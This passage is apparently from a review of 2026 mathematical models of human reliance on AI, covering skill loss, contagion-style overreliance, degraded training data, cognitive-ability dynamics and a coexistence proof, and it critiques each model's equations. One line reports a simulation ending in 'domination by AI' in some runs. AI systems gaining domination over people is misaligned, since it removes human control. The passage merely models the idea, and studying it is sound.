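Huang and Vishnoi list three results that would count against their account. A person's position relative to the estimated boundary might fail to predict later unaided performance, early reliance might have no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled, or a more capable AI might leave the boundary where it was. The trials of students and programmers can't test for any of these, because that would require repeated measurements of both skill and delegation in the same people.

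### When losing a skill does no harm

Even if relying on AI does erode people's skills and leave them dependent on it, that might not matter. Few people mind that they can no longer work out a square root by hand, since a calculator is always within reach. On this view, tests without AI put people in conditions they will rarely meet, and the time they would have spent practising is better spent on something else.

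The strength of the argument depends on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose an AI has a skill of 0.95 and an error of 0.0025, while a person who has lost the skill makes an error of 1 when working alone. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of her tasks, her average error is about 0.012, which matches that of an unaided person with a skill of 0.89. At 5%, her average error rises to 0.052, equivalent to a skill of 0.77. She is still better off relying on the AI for work she could never have done that well herself.

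Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate in colonoscopies by 8.1 percentage points while it was on. If AI ran during every examination, a decline in doctors' unaided performance might do patients little harm. But after the Polish centres they studied introduced AI, it was off for 47% of the examinations in the study, so those patients were exposed to the decline in the doctors' unaided detection rate.

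Losing a skill matters more when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, either the learner or the AI does each task, and nobody checks the result. Suppose an AI does 90% of tasks perfectly and fails completely at the rest. Its average skill is 0.9, but its average error is 0.1, the same as that of an AI whose skill is 0.68 on every task. A person could remove most of that error by recognizing the failures and redoing those tasks, but not after years of delegating everything. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between people who had used AI and those who hadn't was widest on the questions about finding errors in code.

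## Models of reliance across whole populations (2026)

The learner in the skill-delegation model decides how much to hand over by comparing her own errors with the AI's. Most people also notice what others do. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives the example of a professional who sees more and more colleagues accepting AI answers without checking them. If she stops checking too, her colleagues see one more person doing the same. Models of a single user omit this effect, which can spread reliance even if nobody's skill has changed.

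People also affect one another through the AI, because what they write becomes training data for later models. If they think less carefully or let a model do the writing, everyone who uses those later models may get worse answers.

### When degraded work becomes training data

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, combine two lines of research. One suggests that people engage less with work they hand to AI. The other concerns model collapse, the loss of diversity in models trained repeatedly on model-written text. Their variables are human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and model capability M:

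dH/dt = a·(1 − u) − b·u·H + r₁

dQ/dt = c·H − d·A + r₂

dM/dt = e·Q − f·S + r₃

Here u is the share of thinking that people offload. A is AI-generated content, which grows with offloading and model capability (A = α·u·M). S is the resulting contamination of training data, which is proportional to A. The r terms are outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation.

Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. With little offloading, all three variables grow together. With moderate offloading and enough outside help, they settle at an acceptable level. Past a critical value of u, the good equilibrium loses stability and the system moves to a state with poor data and little diversity.

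The printed equations don't produce that threshold. For any fixed u above zero they are linear, with a single equilibrium that is always stable. Q and M even restrain each other, since a better model generates more AI content, which lowers data quality and so weakens the model. Human capacity settles at

H = [a·(1 − u) + r₁] / (b·u)

If a and b are 1 and there is no outside help, this is 4 at u = 0.2, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8. Data quality falls along a similarly smooth curve. Wu and colleagues place the critical value where that curve's gradient changes most, but a smooth curve can have such a point without any equilibrium losing stability. A real threshold could appear if people offloaded more as models improved or as their own capacity declined, but these equations keep u constant, so neither change affects how much people offload.

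### Reliance as a contagion

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* adapts the mathematics of epidemics. A fraction *e* of the population uses AI casually for advice and support, a fraction *a* depends on it, and the rest, *h*, rely mainly on other people. A fourth variable, *R*, measures relational capital, the extent to which people have human support they trust and find satisfying, on a scale from 0 to 1.

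de/dt = Λ(R)·(e + a)·h − (κ + δ)·e

da/dt = κ·e − Γ(R)·a

dR/dt = ρ·h·(1 − R) − σ·(a + θ·e)·R

The first term works like infection, because existing users make AI use seem normal to people who haven't started. Casual users become dependent at rate κ or give up at rate δ. As relational capital R falls, the adoption rate Λ(R) rises and the rate of leaving dependence Γ(R) falls, so someone with fewer people to turn to is more likely to start using AI and slower to recover from dependence on it.

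As with a disease, small outbreaks grow if each new user brings in more than one other. The table shows this calculation with Wang's illustrative values, in the model's own units of time.

| | Relational capital intact (R = 1) | Relational capital gone (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time as a casual user | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Chance of becoming dependent | 69% | 69% |
| Average time dependent, for those who become so | 2 | 20 |
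| Average total time as a user | 3.45 | 15.86 |
| New users brought in per unit of time | 0.2465 | 0.8465 |
| New users brought in altogether | 0.85 | 13.4 |

When relational capital is intact, each user brings in 0.85 others, so a small outbreak dies out. A large outbreak erodes relational capital as it spreads, and if relational capital stayed below about 0.94, each user would bring in more than one other. The system therefore has two stable states. Use dies out in one, and in the other 26% of people are casual users, 48% are dependent, and relational capital has fallen to 0.29. The saddle point on the boundary between the two basins of attraction has 12% casual users, 9% dependent users and relational capital of 0.83.

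In this example, the trap exists whenever the number at full relational capital is above about 0.69, so keeping it below 1 is not enough to prevent a trap. Removing the trap by discouraging adoption alone would require cutting the baseline adoption rate by about 19%, from 0.2465 to 0.201.

Wang also proves that a population recovers from any starting state if the number stays below 1 even when relational capital is gone (R = 0). This condition is much stricter than necessary in the example, where the trap disappears when the number at R = 0 is still 12.7.

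Contact between groups can make even a small outbreak of reliance grow. Wang connects 30 groups in two tight communities, which effectively adds 0.08 to the adoption rate. Each user brings in (0.2465 + 0.08) × 3.45, or about 1.13 others, so reliance spreads through the network even though each group would have recovered on its own.

Under the illustrative values, with full human support, dependent users return to relying on people at a rate of 0.5 and casual users at only 0.15. Oddly, making casual users dependent sooner would therefore slow the spread of AI use at first.

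### Two kinds of intelligence and a fast machine

Jolakoski and colleagues model a single representative person and leave a population version to later work, but they include the effect of human ability on AI as well as the reverse. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and Y is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Without AI,

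dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244·X + 0.125·Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155·Y + 0.161·X

The two abilities support each other and settle at about 88 and 105 on a scale like an IQ test's. Machine capability Z adjusts so quickly that it stays near its ceiling, K₀ + 0.22·X + 0.31·Y, where K₀ doesn't depend on people. As Z rises relative to human ability, AI changes the coefficients on X and Y. Jolakoski and colleagues choose the direction and maximum size of each change.

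If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, perhaps because people no longer work through what they learn, knowledge falls. It then supports reasoning less, and the decline in reasoning lowers knowledge further. If the maximum change is 1.5 times the original coefficient, the healthy equilibrium meets a saddle at K₀ = 11.98 and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond that point, no equilibrium with positive knowledge remains. The model's starting machine capability is about 52, based on benchmark scores published in 2025, on a scale where 100 represents a well-educated adult. The critical K₀ would raise it to about 64 if human ability didn't change.

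Recovery slows before the equilibrium disappears. When K₀ is 2 below the critical value, a disturbance takes about 28 years to shrink to roughly a third of its size. When K₀ is 0.005 below, it takes 431 years.

Knowledge and reasoning can keep oscillating only if AI reverses the effect of knowledge on reasoning, so that people use what they know instead of thinking. More reasoning then builds knowledge, which suppresses reasoning, and knowledge declines in turn until reasoning recovers. These swings die out if reasoning is damped enough. If AI also weakens that damping past a threshold, the equilibrium becomes unstable and a steady cycle replaces it, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. In the paper's example, each cycle lasts 31.5 years.

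Fluid intelligence varies between 8.6 and 42.6 during that cycle. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, even the peak is almost four standard deviations below the mean. Jolakoski and colleagues also searched for cycles with both scores between 40 and 140, using smaller AI effects, and found none. The equations produce an oscillation that has no obvious counterpart in people.

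### A proof of stable coexistence

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems each supply something the other needs and institutions keep the exchange fair and reversible. Every person and AI system has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of developmental freedom. If x is the list of all these quantities, the model is

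J(x) = b·x − ½·xᵀAx − ¼·Σνᵢxᵢ⁴

dx/dt = ∇J(x)

J is a score for the state of society, b is outside support, and the last term limits growth. In the second equation, the whole society moves in the direction that increases J fastest. The matrix A is the weighted sum of self-regulation, governance and a penalty for conflict, minus weighted mutual benefit.

Chakraborty proves that if A is positive definite, society reaches the same equilibrium from every starting state (global asymptotic stability). A is positive definite if the weakest damping in the system is stronger than the strongest mutual reinforcement. J then has only one maximum, and the difference between that maximum and J's current value is a Lyapunov function.

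With one variable, the equation is dx/dt = b − A·x − ν·x³. If self-regulation is 1, governance is 0.5 and mutual benefit is 1.2, then A is 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and there is one stable equilibrium. Without governance, A falls to −0.2, and if outside support (b) is zero, there are two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them. The toy model of a user and a chatbot has the same pitchfork bifurcation.

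The proof depends on two assumptions, that society always moves to increase a single shared score and that damping exceeds reinforcement. The term that limits growth isn't needed when A is positive definite. The shared score rules out the kind of conflict Chasnov and colleagues created in the laboratory, where a machine lowered its own cost by raising the person's. It also rules out cycles, because a score that keeps rising can't return to an earlier value. Governance stabilizes the model because it is defined as a form of damping. The penalty for conflict enters A with the same sign, so increasing it also makes the stability condition easier to meet.

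Chakraborty ran a separate simulation with four variables from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. It ended in coexistence from 52.5% of them, in domination by AI from 40.5%, and in a state of little benefit to anyone from the other 7%. A system that met the theorem's conditions would have ended in the same place every time, so the proof doesn't apply to this one. In this simulation, too much governance prevented domination but also suppressed useful AI development.

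### Different ideas of a healthy society

| Model | Healthy state | What AI does to people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | High human capacity, good data and capable models | Offloading reduces their cognitive capacity |
| Wang | Nobody relies on AI for support | Use erodes their relationships |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | The abilities of a person without AI, or higher | Strengthens or weakens their abilities, depending on the chosen coefficients |
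| Chakraborty | People and AI systems both do well | Benefits them if the exchange is reciprocal and governed |

A town where most people occasionally consult a chatbot and are glad they do could count as a success by the standard in the last row but a partial failure by Wang's.

Each model's assumptions about AI limit the results it can produce. In Wang's equations, using AI can only lower relational capital, so they can't account for the trials in which a chatbot relieved loneliness. The model by Jolakoski and colleagues allows for benefits, because AI can weaken fluid reasoning directly but strengthen the contribution of fluid reasoning to knowledge. Both abilities end up higher than without AI if the second effect is more than 1.89 times the first, each measured relative to its original coefficient.

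### What unfitted models can show

The modellers mostly chose their parameters and varied them instead of estimating them from data. Jolakoski and colleagues know of no multi-year record of people's abilities under sustained AI use, so they took their baseline from an illustrative path of normal ageing and varied the effects of AI. Wu and colleagues don't present their equations as a quantitatively validated model, and Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of internal consistency.

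Biswas defends such models as a way to find out which mechanisms are enough to produce a pattern and the direction of each one's effect. In the paper's simulation, 400 simulated people repeatedly chose whether to work alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, 4% of choices were to check. This rose to 12% when checking was made much easier, and to nearly 100% when other people's checking was made highly visible. The percentages depend on the simulation's settings, but an employer could test whether making checking visible increases it more than making it easier.

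Researchers can also use a model to decide what to measure. To estimate Wang's parameters, they would have to follow the same people over time, rather than just count users, and record how often those people move between relying on others, casual use and dependence. They would also need to compare people who have strong human support with people who have weak support.

The main objection is that a threshold may come from the form of the equations. Biswas provides a clear example. If everyone is alike, the share of people who use AI unchecked, u, settles where

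u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·(s·u − c)))

Here s is the influence of other people's unchecked use, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how consistently people choose the better option. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the model has stable equilibria at 7% and 93%, with a tipping point at 50%. But when Biswas simulated people who differed in ability and kept learning, the tipping point disappeared. Checking declined smoothly from 29% to 0.2% as social influence rose, and the population ended in the same place whether it began with high or low trust in AI. Biswas therefore expects real-world overreliance to build gradually, which would make it harder to notice.

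The threshold found by Jolakoski and colleagues depends on how much of what maintains knowledge comes from a constant input rather than from fluid reasoning, which their data can't determine. In their baseline, the constant input provides 13%, and a healthy equilibrium can disappear only if AI's maximum effect on fluid reasoning's contribution is at least 1.23 times that contribution's original size. If the constant input provided 30%, the threshold would be 1.87. Both versions give the same healthy equilibrium without AI, but an effect of 1.5 can remove it only in the baseline.

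*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) is a rare attempt to fit a model of reliance on AI across a population. The model combines skill loss with social pressure to delegate. In simulations of 100 people, average skill collapsed once AI reached about 85% of expert ability. Equations for an average person predicted 46% to 152% more skill loss than the simulations, because the equations leave out people who adopt AI slowly and keep their skills.

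Park and colleagues' largest dataset was 102 average scores from the PISA school mathematics tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model accounted for 94.6% of the variance with three parameters, but much of that fit may reflect lasting differences between countries. The three parameters can't explain why Finland began far ahead of Indonesia, so each country's starting score apparently came from the data. Park and colleagues also used internet adoption as a substitute for delegation and fed it into the model from outside. The fit therefore didn't use the equation in which people delegate more as AI outperforms them, which the trap depends on.

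Park and colleagues accept that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the existence of a threshold. The threshold follows from the nonlinear form of their equations. They propose testing whether skill drops abruptly as AI improves, and whether it fails to return when people stop using AI. The first test should already be possible, because GPT-4 reached the supposed threshold on their benchmark scale in March 2023.
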